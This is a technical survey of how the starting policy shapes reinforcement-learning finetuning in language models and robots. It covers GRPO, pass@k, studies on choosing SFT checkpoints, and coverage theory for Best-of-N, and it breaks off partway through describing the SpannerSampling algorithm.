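# How the initial policy shapes reinforcement-learning finetuning, in language models and robots

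## Two-stage training and why the starting point matters

Developers now use a two-stage training method for both language models and robots. In the first stage, pretraining, a neural network learns to imitate a large set of examples, such as web pages and books for a language model or recordings of a human operator for a robot. In the second stage, reinforcement-learning finetuning, the network attempts tasks itself, a scoring procedure grades each attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning (RL) is the general name for learning from the outcomes of actions.

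Both stages train a policy, a model that gives probabilities to possible outputs in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the output is the next piece of text. For a robot, the situation is the readings from its cameras and joint sensors, and the output is a movement. The initial policy is the one RL finetuning starts from. In language work it may be a base model, which has had no training beyond pretraining, but many developers first add supervised finetuning (SFT), which is more imitation on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as worked solutions to maths problems. DeepSeek-AI (2025) reports on both routes in *DeepSeek-R1*. The company applied RL directly to a base model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), producing DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For DeepSeek-R1, it did a round of SFT before RL.

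### Pretraining as imitation

In robotics, the standard form of imitation is behavioural cloning (BC), which *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes. A demonstrator performs a task several times while a computer records the states and actions in sequence. BC then trains a policy to predict the recorded action from the recorded state. The recordings aren't labelled as successes or failures, so if the demonstrator fumbles one grasp in five, a faithful clone will fumble about as often.

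*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that language pretraining is a form of behavioural cloning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and adding that token to the text gives the next state. Behavioural cloning with a logarithmic loss chooses the policy that maximises the sum, over every position in every training document, of log π(next token | text so far), where π is the probability that the policy gives. This is the usual next-token objective. Its negative is the cross-entropy loss, the standard pretraining loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the data.

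Actions take different forms in language models and robots. A language model chooses from a fixed vocabulary and can give each token its own probability. A robot's action is a list of real numbers, so the possible actions can't be listed in a finite table. Diffusion policies are one common way to handle this. As *Beyond Validation Loss* (Sun, Simchowitz and Song, 2026) describes, training mixes a demonstrated action chunk a₀ (a short sequence of movements) with random noise ε to get aₜ = αₜa₀ + σₜε, then trains a network to predict the noise from aₜ and the robot's observation. At run time, the policy starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until a usable action chunk remains. Different starting noise can produce different movements in the same situation, and RL later has to work with this variation.

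### One round of finetuning: sample, score, update

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a method that Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for language models, shows the steps clearly. The current policy produces a group of answers to the same question: 64 of them in the DeepSeekMath experiments, 16 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The answers differ because the computer draws each token at random from the policy's probabilities. A program then scores them. For a maths problem it compares the final answer with a reference and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Finally, GRPO computes an advantage for each answer,

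advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation,

and adjusts the network so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative one less so. A clipping rule limits how much the method can gain from any single large change, and a penalty discourages drift away from a reference copy of the policy. The next round samples from the updated policy.

If one answer in a group of eight is right, the group average is 0.125, and the right answer gets a normalized advantage of about +2.65 while each wrong one gets about −0.38. If four of the eight are right, the advantages are +1 and −1. A right answer therefore gets more weight in the update when right answers are rare, provided that the policy samples one.

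GRPO uses a group average in place of the value function, or critic, that many other RL methods keep. A critic is a second learned model that estimates how much future reward follows from a state, or from a particular action in it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older method on which GRPO builds, uses a critic to judge whether an outcome was better than expected. For a language model, the critic is usually about as large as the policy. DeepSeek-AI adds that in long reasoning the final score is hard to predict from a partial answer, because later text may revise or contradict what came before.

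Best-of-N improves results without changing the policy. It draws N outputs and keeps the one that scores highest. For a question with a checkable answer, the checker can do the scoring. A robot has to move before anyone can see how the movement turns out, so Wagenmaker and colleagues score with a critic instead. They run the pretrained policy many times, label each run a success or a failure, and train the critic on the results. Then, at each step, the policy proposes N actions and the robot executes the one the critic rates highest.

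### Pass@1 and pass@k

The plainest measure of a policy is pass@1, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over tasks. Another name for it is reliability. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at the same task succeeds, again averaged over tasks. If a policy succeeds at one task with probability q, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − q)^k, so for that task

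pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)^k.

When the score is simply right or wrong and the checker is perfect, pass@N is also the success rate of Best-of-N.

In practice q is unknown, so researchers estimate pass@k from a batch of recorded attempts. If c of n answers to a question are correct, *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) estimates pass@k as 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k answers out of n. The fraction is the share of those picks that contain no correct answer. For robots, Sun and colleagues define a "task" as one starting arrangement of the scene. They reset a simulator to that arrangement, run the policy k times, and check whether any run succeeded.

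The order of averaging matters a lot. If policy A succeeds half the time on each of two tasks, and policy B always succeeds on one and never on the other, both have an average pass@1 of 50%. But A's average pass@8 is 99.6%, while B's average pass@k is 50% for every k.

### The initial policy collects its own training data

Pretraining uses examples that already exist, whereas in RL finetuning the policy generates them. The starting point matters basically because scoring can only pick out behaviour that the policy has produced. DeepSeek-AI says its base model's pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, which let the model produce plausible candidate solutions. RL could then identify and strengthen the good ones. DeepSeek-R1-Zero could already solve some competition problems when RL began. Its pass@1 on AIME 2024, an American competition for strong school mathematicians,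 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during RL.

What happens nearer to zero is a matter of simple probability. Suppose GRPO works with groups of 8 attempts and a pass/fail reward.

| Chance q that one attempt succeeds | Chance that all 8 fail | Pass@8 | Average number of groups needed to get one with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 99.6% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 43% | 57% | 1.8 |
| 0.001 | 99% | 0.8% | 125 |

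When every attempt in a group fails, every reward equals the group average, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. This almost never happens at q = 0.5, but at q = 0.1 it wastes a little under half of the computation. At q = 0.001, the policy can still solve the task occasionally, but about 99 groups in 100 are wasted.

Raising q from 0.001 to 0.01 increases pass@1 by less than one percentage point, which an ordinary evaluation would hardly detect. But it raises the share of groups containing a success nearly tenfold, from 0.8% to 7.7%. Small differences in a policy's rare behaviors can therefore affect the early course of RL more than you would expect from pass@1.

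GRPO also learns nothing from groups in which every attempt succeeds, since their rewards are identical too. With groups of 8, about 99% of policy A's groups contain both successes and failures, so GRPO can learn from them. None of policy B's groups contain both, on either task. Although B has the same pass@1 as A, GRPO therefore cannot improve it on these two tasks unless training on other tasks happens to change its behaviour on them.

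In practice, the problem is somewhat milder than the arithmetic suggests. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that the penalty for drifting from the reference policy still acts on a group with uniform rewards, though it carries no information about how to succeed. The training procedure in that work saves up attempts with non-zero advantage until there are enough for an update. DAPO, a later relative of GRPO, discards uniform groups, and *NGRPO* (2025) proposes a variant that tries to learn from the all-wrong ones. None of these methods supplies a correct answer that the policy has not yet produced. According to *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026), a growing share of prompts gets only correct answers as training goes on, which also shrinks the useful part of each batch.

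### Text is cheap to sample, robot trials are not

A low q hurts more when fewer attempts are practical. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training took 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers. At that scale, more sampling can partly overcome a success rate of one in a thousand. Wagenmaker and colleagues, working with a physical robot arm, had ten human demonstrations for pretraining and 100 trials per task for finetuning. With 100 trials at q = 0.001, the chance of seeing even one success is below 10%. Sun and colleagues judge that estimating pass@k on real robots is impractical because it takes many runs from matched starting positions, so they estimate it in simulation.

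Continuous actions add a further difficulty. A language model can reproduce the demonstrator's token exactly, but a robot's real-valued movement is nearly always slightly off, and each error changes the state from which the next movement starts. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that on some problems, any smooth, deterministic imitator that learns only from demonstrations makes errors in execution that are exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than its errors on the demonstration data. This happens even though disturbances in these problems die away by themselves and the demonstrator's behaviour is smooth and deterministic. With discrete tokens, the growth is at most polynomial, and Foster and colleagues show that training with the logarithmic loss can eliminate it under suitable conditions.

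The result is a worst case, and there are known ways to avoid it. In simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, diffusion policies held up better than a plain regression policy, and executing actions in chunks of four or eight helped further. Still, robot finetuning has to balance variety against precision. RL needs some variety among the attempts, but a robot drops the cup if its movements vary too much. Language models face the same conflict to a lesser degree.

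### The puzzle

Developers mostly assume that the policy that performs best before RL is also the best starting point for it. Kang and colleagues report that separate teams in industry often run SFT and RL, and that the SFT team tunes for the highest score after SFT on the assumption that the lead will last through RL. Wagenmaker and colleagues agree that stronger pretrained policies are generally preferred as starting points, but write that it is otherwise "not well understood" how pretraining affects finetuning. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) reach much the same view from the theory of language models in *The Coverage Principle*, and add that cross-entropy loss, which pretraining minimizes, can be a poor guide to how well the model does later.

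An explanation of why some policies improve faster or end higher under RL than others with the same initial success rate would have to identify a property of the initial policy that differs between them and can be measured before RL begins. Researchers have looked for this property in coverage (how much probability the policy gives to good behaviour, including good behaviour it rarely shows), the reasoning habits a language model learns from its data, the variety of a policy's failures, and how well a critic can learn from its attempts. Average success is the natural benchmark for all of these because most developers already measure it.

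## Does a higher success rate before finetuning mean a higher one after it?

Developers assume that a higher success rate before RL finetuning means a higher one after it, both when they choose a base model and when they later choose among SFT checkpoints (saved copies) of that model. The evidence supports this assumption fairly well for base models. It is much weaker for SFT checkpoints, and in some experiments the checkpoint with the best score before RL led to the worst final model.

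### The case for starting strong

The basic argument for a higher starting success rate is that RL needs successes to learn from. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) claims that SFT quality limits what RL can reach. Its example is a model that solves 10% of maths problems, which RL might raise to 80%, while a model that solves none would make no progress. This example supports only the claim that a policy needs some successes, not that more successes before RL lead to more after it. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that SFT followed by RL is common practice and typically gives the highest reported performance. That is a reason to do SFT, but it doesn't help a developer decide which SFT checkpoint to keep.

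*DeepSeek-R1* reports that, early in the project, RL on base models with 7 and 16 billion parameters produced no meaningful improvement on AIME competition problems. As their answers grew longer, these models began to repeat themselves and did not use the extra length well. RL did produce large gains on models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-AI recommends using large models to test RL without SFT.

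These models differed in size, design and training data as well as in their starting scores, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. RL can also work on a 7B model. After DeepSeek-AI ran about 10,000 RL updates on Qwen2-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for its conventionally finetuned version.

A second experiment compared RL with distillation, meaning SFT on the outputs of a stronger model. DeepSeek-AI finetuned a 32B Qwen model on 800,000 samples generated with DeepSeek-R1, and separately trained a 32B Qwen base model with RL for more than 10,000 steps. The distilled model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 against 47.0% for the RL model, and 57.2% against 40.2% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. With a good enough teacher, SFT can therefore make a smaller model perform better than RL alone does. DeepSeek-AI did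 not run RL on its distilled models, so the experiment does not show how much RL would have improved them.

DeepSeek's main model, DeepSeek-R1, fits the assumption less well. DeepSeek-R1-Zero produced text that was hard to read and mixed languages, so the company began training DeepSeek-R1 with SFT on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. The table shows pass@1 on five tests for R1-Zero and for the R1 checkpoints before and after the first round of RL.

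| Test | R1-Zero (RL only) | After initial SFT | After SFT and first RL round |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 |
| CNMO 2024 (maths) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 |

Before RL, R1-Zero scored 15.6% on AIME 2024 and the SFT route scored 59.0%. After RL, the SFT route was about four points behind, though it stayed ahead on code and instruction-following. The comparison isn't clean, because the SFT route also had a reward for keeping to one language, which DeepSeek-AI found to lower performance slightly, and a lower limit on answer length than R1-Zero had late in its training. Still, the company concludes that SFT may impede a model's exploration, since the human-written answers the model learns to imitate often leave out steps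 such as checking one's own work.

### A direct test on three models

Kang and colleagues tested the assumption directly, using more than a million GPU hours. They gave Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-base many different SFT treatments each, then trained every resulting checkpoint with GRPO. In some comparisons, the SFT examples came from one dataset and the treatments differed in the number of examples, the number of epochs (passes through the data) or the learning rate. In others, the training procedure stayed the same and the examples were the shortest solutions in the dataset, the longest, a random sample or a mixture.

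Each RL run lasted three epochs and took up to five days on a machine with eight GPUs. The researchers measured pass@1, averaged over 64 attempts per question, on seven mathematics benchmarks ranging from school word problems to olympiad questions.

Checkpoints that scored higher before RL tended to score higher after it, but the relationship was loose. For Llama, the score after SFT explained 43% of the variation in the final score in a linear fit (R² = 0.43, a correlation of about 0.66). A developer who chose a checkpoint by its SFT score alone would do better than chance but would often pick the wrong one.

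Extra SFT epochs were one reason the score before RL was a poor guide to the score after it. Mistral's score after SFT kept rising for up to four epochs on the same data, while its score after RL levelled off after two. In another comparison, eight epochs used four times the SFT computation of two and gave a better score after SFT, but a visibly worse one after RL. Some repetition can still help. In most experiments, two epochs on half of the examples beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after RL. But in some Llama runs, SFT on varied, unrepeated examples scored about 5 points lower on the MATH-500 test than SFT on repeated ones before RL, and 5.94 points higher after it. The best number of epochs probably depends on the dataset and the learning rate, and the SFT score keeps rising beyond that number.

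Training on the shortest solutions raised the SFT score faster than training on a random sample, but led to significantly lower scores after RL. Kang and colleagues suggest that short solutions resemble what the model already writes, so it learns them easily and gains little reasoning ability from them. As the number of short examples grew, Mistral's SFT score first fell below that of the untouched model and then recovered, and its score after RL followed the same path more slowly. For some amounts of data, a developer looking at the SFT score could therefore think SFT had helped, even though the final model was worse than it would have been without SFT. Many published methods for selecting SFT data favour simple or natural-looking examples, so this problem could be widespread.

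For Qwen3, the score after SFT was almost useless for predicting the score after RL. Adding more SFT examples raised the SFT score substantially but did not change the final score. Choosing different examples did change it. SFT on the longest solutions, or on a mixture of 10,000 of the longest and 10,000 of the shortest, improved the final score, and the mixture gave the best Qwen3 model in the study. Other selections left Qwen3 significantly worse after RL, although they all raised its score before RL.

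### Better predictors: pass@64 and held-out loss

Kang and colleagues propose two replacements for pass@1 that a developer can measure before RL starts. One is pass@64, because they reason that RL mostly turns solutions a policy finds occasionally into ones it finds reliably. The other is held-out loss, the cross-entropy loss on examples from the SFT dataset that the model did not train on. With more training epochs, the model's accuracy keeps improving, but its held-out loss starts to rise at some point and eventually rises steeply. A rising held-out loss is a standard sign that the model is memorising its training examples. Checkpoints with a high held-out loss gained less from RL.

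The table gives each predictor's Spearman rank correlation with the final score. The correlation is 1 when the predictor ranks the checkpoints in exactly the same order as their final scores, and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

| What varied in SFT | Model | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Number of examples and epochs | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
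| Which examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | 0.94 | not applicable |
| Which examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | 0.98 | not applicable |

Predicting the checkpoints' final scores is harder than predicting their order. Kang and colleagues fitted a line to some of the checkpoints, used it to predict the others, and repeated this for 100 random splits. With five Llama checkpoints for fitting and eleven for testing, the average R² was 0.57 for pass@1, 0.87 for pass@64 and 0.88 for held-out loss. Averaging the predictions from pass@64 and held-out loss raised it to 0.94. For Mistral, with five checkpoints for fitting and five for testing, the values for the three measures were 0.29, 0.57 and 0.79. These varied widely between splits, so only held-out loss looks substantially better than pass@1 for Mistral.

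Held-out loss has no entry in the lower half of the table because it can't compare models that learned from different datasets. The loss is the unpredictability of the data itself plus the distance between the model's probabilities and those of the data. If short solutions have an unpredictability of 0.30 per token and a model trained on them is off by 0.10, its loss is 0.40. If long, exploratory solutions have an unpredictability of 0.50 and a model trained on them is off by only 0.05, its loss is 0.55, which is higher even though the model has learned its data better. Testing both models on the same held-out set doesn't solve this, because the set's style may be more familiar to one model than the other, and a model does badly on text in an unfamiliar style whether or not it has memorised anything. Pass@64 avoids the problem because it counts correct answers in any style.

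The researchers suggest discarding checkpoints that have both a low score and a high held-out loss, then ranking the rest by pass@64. To predict an actual score, a developer would first run RL on a few checkpoints to fit the line. Pass@64 needs at least 64 attempts at every test question, which takes a lot of compute when answers are long, but still far less than several days of RL for every candidate.

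### How far these results reach

These experiments took a lot of compute, but their sample sizes are small. The Mistral comparison of examples and epochs covers ten checkpoints. If a predictor ordered them perfectly except for ranking one checkpoint three places too high, the rank correlation would be 0.93. If it ranked that checkpoint five places too high, the correlation would be 0.82. One or two checkpoints could therefore account for the gap between 0.92 for pass@64 and 0.78 for pass@1. But pass@64 has the advantage in all four rows of the table, so luck is a less likely explanation.

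The table leaves out Qwen3 because its checkpoints' scores after finetuning were so close that Kang and colleagues treat it as a qualitative example. The two predictors have therefore been shown to work only on the models for which pass@1 was already a fair guide, and not on Qwen3, for which pass@1 failed most clearly.

The final score is also the best result from at least four RL runs per SFT treatment, with at least four checkpoints evaluated over the course of training. A maximum over many noisy measurements tends to be too high, especially for treatments whose results vary a lot, and it doesn't show whether a run peaked early and then got worse. The study covers only mathematics, GRPO, and models with at most 12B parameters. A later section describes a similar comparison of robot checkpoints by Sun and colleagues.

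### Tests on code, logic puzzles and corrupted data

Several studies from 2026 extend this work to other tasks and training methods. Their models have 8B parameters or fewer, and none tests agents that carry out long tasks with tools, so any conclusions about the largest models are extrapolations.

In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems for between 1 and 5.8 epochs, then gave each checkpoint 400 steps of GRPO with groups of eight. They tested the models on 40 problems and repeated the whole experiment with three random seeds. They also measured action entropy, which is how spread out the model's choices are, at the first token of the answer.

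| SFT epochs | Pass@1 before RL | Entropy before RL | Best pass@10 during RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.1% | 0.227 | 80.6% |
| 1.9 | 16.3% | 0.163 | 75.0% |
| 2.9 | 15.9% | 0.156 | 67.1% |
| 3.8 | 17.3% | 0.171 | 60.8% |
| 5.8 | 18.7% | 0.120 | 48.1% |

The checkpoint with the highest pass@1 was the worst one to finetune, in every seed. Pass@64 would not have predicted this, because before RL it lay between 89.7% and 93.2% for all five checkpoints. Aphale and Liu attribute the reversal to the model's answers becoming less varied. With groups of eight answers, more than half of all groups have identical rewards once the chance of success falls below 8.3%, and GRPO then learns very little. All five checkpoints started above that threshold. In one detailed run, the most heavily trained checkpoint's chance of success had dropped to 8.5% by step 50 and to 2.0% by step 200.

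The same experiment on DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B showed no reversal. Its checkpoints started RL with a pass@1 between 35% and 41%, far above the danger threshold. After RL, their pass@10 ranged from 84.1% to 88.4%, and they ranked in the same order by pass@10 as they had before RL. A policy that already has a high success rate can apparently tolerate a good deal of overtraining.

A second evaluation makes the Qwen result look less dramatic. When Aphale and Liu drew 128 attempts per problem instead of 20, pass@10 after RL ranged only from 55.3% to 64.3%, and it was lower than before RL for all five checkpoints. So 400 steps of GRPO narrowed all five policies, and the heavily trained ones most. In this experiment, pass@1 was also at least as informative a predictor as entropy, but in the opposite direction. The rank correlation with the best pass@10 was −0.75 for pass@1 and +0.69 for entropy, so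 checkpoints with a lower pass@1 tended to reach a higher best pass@10.

Changing the SFT method, instead of its length, can have the same effect. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on logic puzzles with several published SFT variants and then gave them all the same GRPO training. One variant trains only on the tokens to which the model already gives a fairly high probability. It gave Qwen3-1.7B the best score after SFT and the worst after RL, below ordinary SFT. Ranking the checkpoints by pass@k at large k, or by the accuracy of a majority vote over many answers, did not always predict their order after RL either. This is the clearest evidence against treating pass@64 as a general predictor of performance after RL. Kang and colleagues varied the data and the number of epochs but not the SFT objective,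 so their predictor may work less well when the objective changes.

Zhang and colleagues blame a mismatch between the two stages. The SFT solutions come from another model, in their case Qwen3-8B, and some of them continue in ways that the model in training would almost never choose for itself. Effort spent on those passages is wasted, because RL works on the model's own answers. Their remedy, PEAR, gives each token in a solution a weight that depends on what follows it. In simplified form,

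weight of token t = product, over all later tokens j, of π(token j) ÷ β(token j),

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to the token and β the probability that the model which wrote the solution gave it. A token that leads into a passage the trained model finds implausible gets a small weight. Checkpoints trained in this way do not always beat ordinary SFT before RL. After RL they did better at every model size tested. On one set of logic puzzles, Qwen3-1.7B reached 38.3% instead of 13.1%. On mathematics the average gain for most models was four to six points.

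However, a low SFT score is not an advantage in itself. *PriFT* (2026) compares SFT methods using DAPO rather than GRPO for RL. One existing method gave a stronger checkpoint than ordinary SFT but gained less from RL, which is the usual pattern. PriFT, the new method, gave strong checkpoints that RL could still improve, and on Qwen3-8B it scored almost five points higher after RL than the best alternative.

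The most extreme result comes from Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*. They trained OLMo-2-1B on school-level word problems with deliberately corrupted worked solutions. They inserted one of six kinds of mistake, such as a wrong operator or an invented number, at the first or last step of the calculation in 10% to 100% of the examples. They also varied whether the reasoning, the final answer or both were wrong. With a clean baseline, this made 361 versions of the SFT data. Average pass@2 after SFT fell from 43.6% with clean data to 13.8% with fully corrupted data. After GRPO, performance was close to 60% at every level of corruption, and even the worst version finished less than two points below the clean one.

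The correlation between pass@k before RL and the score after it was practically zero for every k from 1 to 32. The final scores hardly differed, which left little for pass@k or any other measure to predict. The experiment does show that a model can lose 30 points of accuracy in SFT without lasting damage if RL can easily restore what it lost.

Misra and colleagues think that SFT mainly taught the model the answer layout that their strict checker required, and that RL taught the arithmetic. In support, they report that RL reached 69.3% when they replaced the word problems in SFT with eight three-line examples of simple addition, all with wrong sums, compared with 60.7% after clean SFT and 35.0% with no SFT. The size of the advantage is uncertain because chance differences between runs may be large. Eight examples with correct sums led to only 60.9%, and it is hard to see why wrong sums should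 be better by eight points.

Whether SFT is worth doing before RL seems to depend on what the base model lacks. OLMo-2-1B needed to learn the answer format. In the logic-puzzle experiments of Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B reached 49.5% with SFT before GRPO and 8.0% with GRPO alone. But in *Jigsaw-R1* (2025), rewards on visual jigsaw puzzles rose from the start of RL, and doing SFT first reduced what RL achieved.

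Even a high score on every component of a task does not guarantee that RL will improve the model. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) trained three small language models on artificial tasks that require several simple operations in sequence. Some checkpoints carried out each operation reliably by itself but did not improve under RL, because their attempts never included a complete correct solution. After a modest amount of supervised training on whole sequences, complete solutions appeared occasionally, and RL then produced large gains.

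## Coverage: how likely the initial policy is to produce good behaviour

Qu's checkpoints did not improve under RL until they had some chance of producing complete solutions. Two policies with the same average success rate can have very different coverage, because coverage depends on which problems each policy solves.

Policies A and B from the first section both have a pass@1 of 50%, but A succeeds half the time on every problem, while B always succeeds on half of the problems and never on the rest. A fails by chance, so more attempts can make up for its failures. On the problems B fails, more attempts never produce a correct answer for a checker to find or for RL to strengthen.

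### Two ways to measure coverage

Theorists measure coverage by comparing the initial policy π₀ with a target policy π* that does the task well. For a problem x and a response y, the ratio π*(y | x) ÷ π₀(y | x) is how many times more often the target produces that response than the initial policy does. At a ratio of 1,000, the initial policy can produce the response, but only a thousandth as often.

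Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, use the largest such ratio, which they call the coverage coefficient:

C_cov = maximum, over all x and y, of π*(y | x) ÷ π₀(y | x).

Low is good. The smallest possible value is 1, when the two policies are identical. Chen and colleagues use a coverage profile, which has a separate value for each number N:

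Cov_N = probability that π*(y | x) ÷ π₀(y | x) ≥ N,

where x is a random problem and y a random response from the target policy. Low is good here too, despite the name. Cov_N is the share of the target's behaviour that the initial policy produces at most 1/N times as often.

To apply these measures to A and B, we can use a target policy that always answers correctly and chooses among the correct answers in the same proportions as the initial policy. If the initial policy solves a problem with probability q, the ratio for every correct answer to that problem is 1/q.

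| Measure | Good direction | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | high | 50% | 50% |
| Pass@8 | high | 99.6% | 50% |
| Coverage coefficient | low | 2 | infinite |
| Cov_8 | low | 0 | 50% |

If B solved its hard problems once in a million attempts instead of never, its coefficient would be a million and its Cov_8 would still be 50%. A policy that matches A on 9,999 problems and always fails on one more has an infinite coefficient, but its Cov_8 is only 0.01%. The coefficient suits worst-case proofs, while the profile is closer to what a developer would want to know.

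### Why the coverage profile governs Best-of-N

Rejection sampling, a standard way to imitate one distribution using draws from another, explains the link. Suppose the ratio is below M for every response to a problem. Rejection sampling draws a response from the initial policy, keeps it with probability (ratio ÷ M), and otherwise draws again. The kept responses have exactly the target's probabilities, and keeping one takes M draws on average. Best-of-N keeps the highest-scoring draw, so it does at least as well if N is large enough for rejection sampling to have kept a response. This procedure can't handle responses with a ratio of M or more. They make up a share Cov_M of the target's responses, so leaving them out lowers the reward by at most Cov_M on a scale from 0 to 1.

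Chen and colleagues prove that if Cov_M is at most one half and N is at least 2M·ln(1/ε), Best-of-N falls short of the target's average reward by at most Cov_M + ε. For example, if Cov_100 is 5% and ε is 1%, 922 attempts per problem are enough to come within six percentage points of the target.

They also prove a converse. For any initial policy, any target and any N, there is a pass/fail reward for which Best-of-N falls short of the target by at least half of Cov_2N. The proof uses a reward that accepts only responses at least 2N times as likely under the target as under the initial policy. N attempts from the initial policy therefore find an accepted response at most half as often as one attempt from the target.

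This converse depends on a worst-case choice of reward, and real checkers are often more lenient. If the target solves a geometry problem with coordinates and the initial policy always solves it with similar triangles, each of the target's responses has a huge ratio, but a checker that compares only final answers accepts both solutions. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest an answer-level version of Cov_N, which compares the probabilities of final answers instead of whole responses. It is never higher than the ordinary version and can be much lower.

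Researchers usually cannot write down the target's probabilities, so they cannot compute Cov_N directly. But with a pass/fail checker and the target used for A and B, Cov_N is the share of problems on which one attempt succeeds with probability 1/N or less. Repeated sampling can estimate this share, and pass@k at large k measures nearly the same thing. This gives a theoretical reason why pass@64 was a good predictor in the experiments of Kang and colleagues. Chen and colleagues tested the link on small transformers that learned to find paths through graphs. Cov_N predicted pass@N about as well as the distance between the model's probabilities and the data's did for small N, and better for large N.

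A developer can also use the profile to bound the shortfall of Best-of-N on a task from how well the model covers the pretraining data. Suppose the data contain a correct response to a problem 10% of the time, and that Cov_(N/10), measured against the data instead of the target, is ε. The shortfall is then at most about 10ε. The bound is looser when correct responses are rarer in the data.

All of this assumes a perfect scorer. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study scoring by a learned reward model that makes errors. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy at first rose with N and then fell, because more draws give more chances of finding a wrong answer that the reward model overrates. They also prove that, for any method that draws from the initial policy and consults the reward model, there are cases in which it falls short of the target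 by at least

¼ × √C × e,

where e is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the initial policy's responses and C is the average ratio over the target's responses. With e = 0.1 and C = 100, the shortfall is 0.25. So with an imperfect scorer, poor coverage limits how good the result can be, as well as how many draws it takes.

### What training needs from the initial policy

Best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged, whereas Foster and colleagues ask what an algorithm needs from the initial policy to train a better one. They measure data use by the number of responses the algorithm has scored, which matters when scoring requires human labour or a slow proof checker. They measure computation separately, by the number of responses the algorithm generates, whether or not it scores them.

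The number of possible responses grows exponentially with length, so no algorithm can list them all. Foster and colleagues therefore allow the algorithm only to request random draws, through what they call a sampling oracle. A weak oracle draws from the initial policy alone. A strong oracle draws from any policy that training could produce. Those policies have a simple form, the linear softmax:

π_θ(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(θ·φ(x, y) / β).

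Here φ(x, y) is a list of d fixed features of the response and θ is a list of d adjustable weights. This form resembles a language model in which training changes only the last layer.

Training aims to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the initial policy, which measures how far the trained policy has drifted. The best policy under this objective multiplies each initial probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Foster and colleagues use this policy as the target, so the ratio of target probability to initial probability can't exceed exp(R_max/β), where R_max is the largest possible reward. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, that limit is about 22,000.

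If policy B gives exactly zero probability to every correct answer on its hard problems, this target does too, and B's coverage coefficient is 1, the best possible value. A softmax policy never gives exactly zero probability to anything, so this case doesn't affect the theorems. But it shows that a low coefficient means only that the penalised optimum is within reach, not that it is good.

**Data.** An algorithm can need only a little scored data even when coverage is poor. In the linear softmax setting, the difference in reward between two responses is a weighted sum of their feature differences, with d unknown weights. A moderate number of well-chosen responses is enough to estimate those weights, so the algorithm can learn which features make a response good without ever scoring a very good one. XPO, an earlier method, does this by adding a bonus to its training objective for responses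 whose reward is still uncertain. It needs on the order of d²/ε² scored responses to come within ε of the optimum, whatever the coverage. OnlineDPO, which has no such bonus and scores whatever the current policy produces, can need at least min{C_cov, exp(R_max/β)} scored responses.

**Computing.** Knowing what a good response looks like is not the same as being able to produce one. Foster and colleagues prove that the number of draws must be at least of the order of

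min{C_cov, exp(R_max/β)},

even with the strong oracle. The exact theorem is slightly weaker. For R_max = 1 it has exp(1/(2β)) in place of exp(1/β), and it requires a large number of features. It also exempts algorithms that score an eighth or more of all possible responses.

The proof uses a worst case with one high-reward response that the initial policy rarely produces. The algorithm has only two ways to find it. It can search for weights θ that make the response likely, but nearly all directions give no information, so the search takes a number of draws exponential in d. Or it can keep drawing from the initial policy until the response turns up, which takes about C_cov draws.

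### SpannerSampling, and why a better training objective is not enough

Foster and colleagues then give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that draws many responses but scores few of them. The computation it requires grows only polynomially with C_cov.

1. For each problem, the algorithm draws many pairs of responses from the initial policy. It computes the difference between the features of the two responses and checks whether that difference points in a direction that the pairs collected so far don't cover. Only then does it have the pair scored and add it to the collection, which they call a spanner. Since there are only d features, the spanner soon stops growing, however many pairs the algorithm draws.
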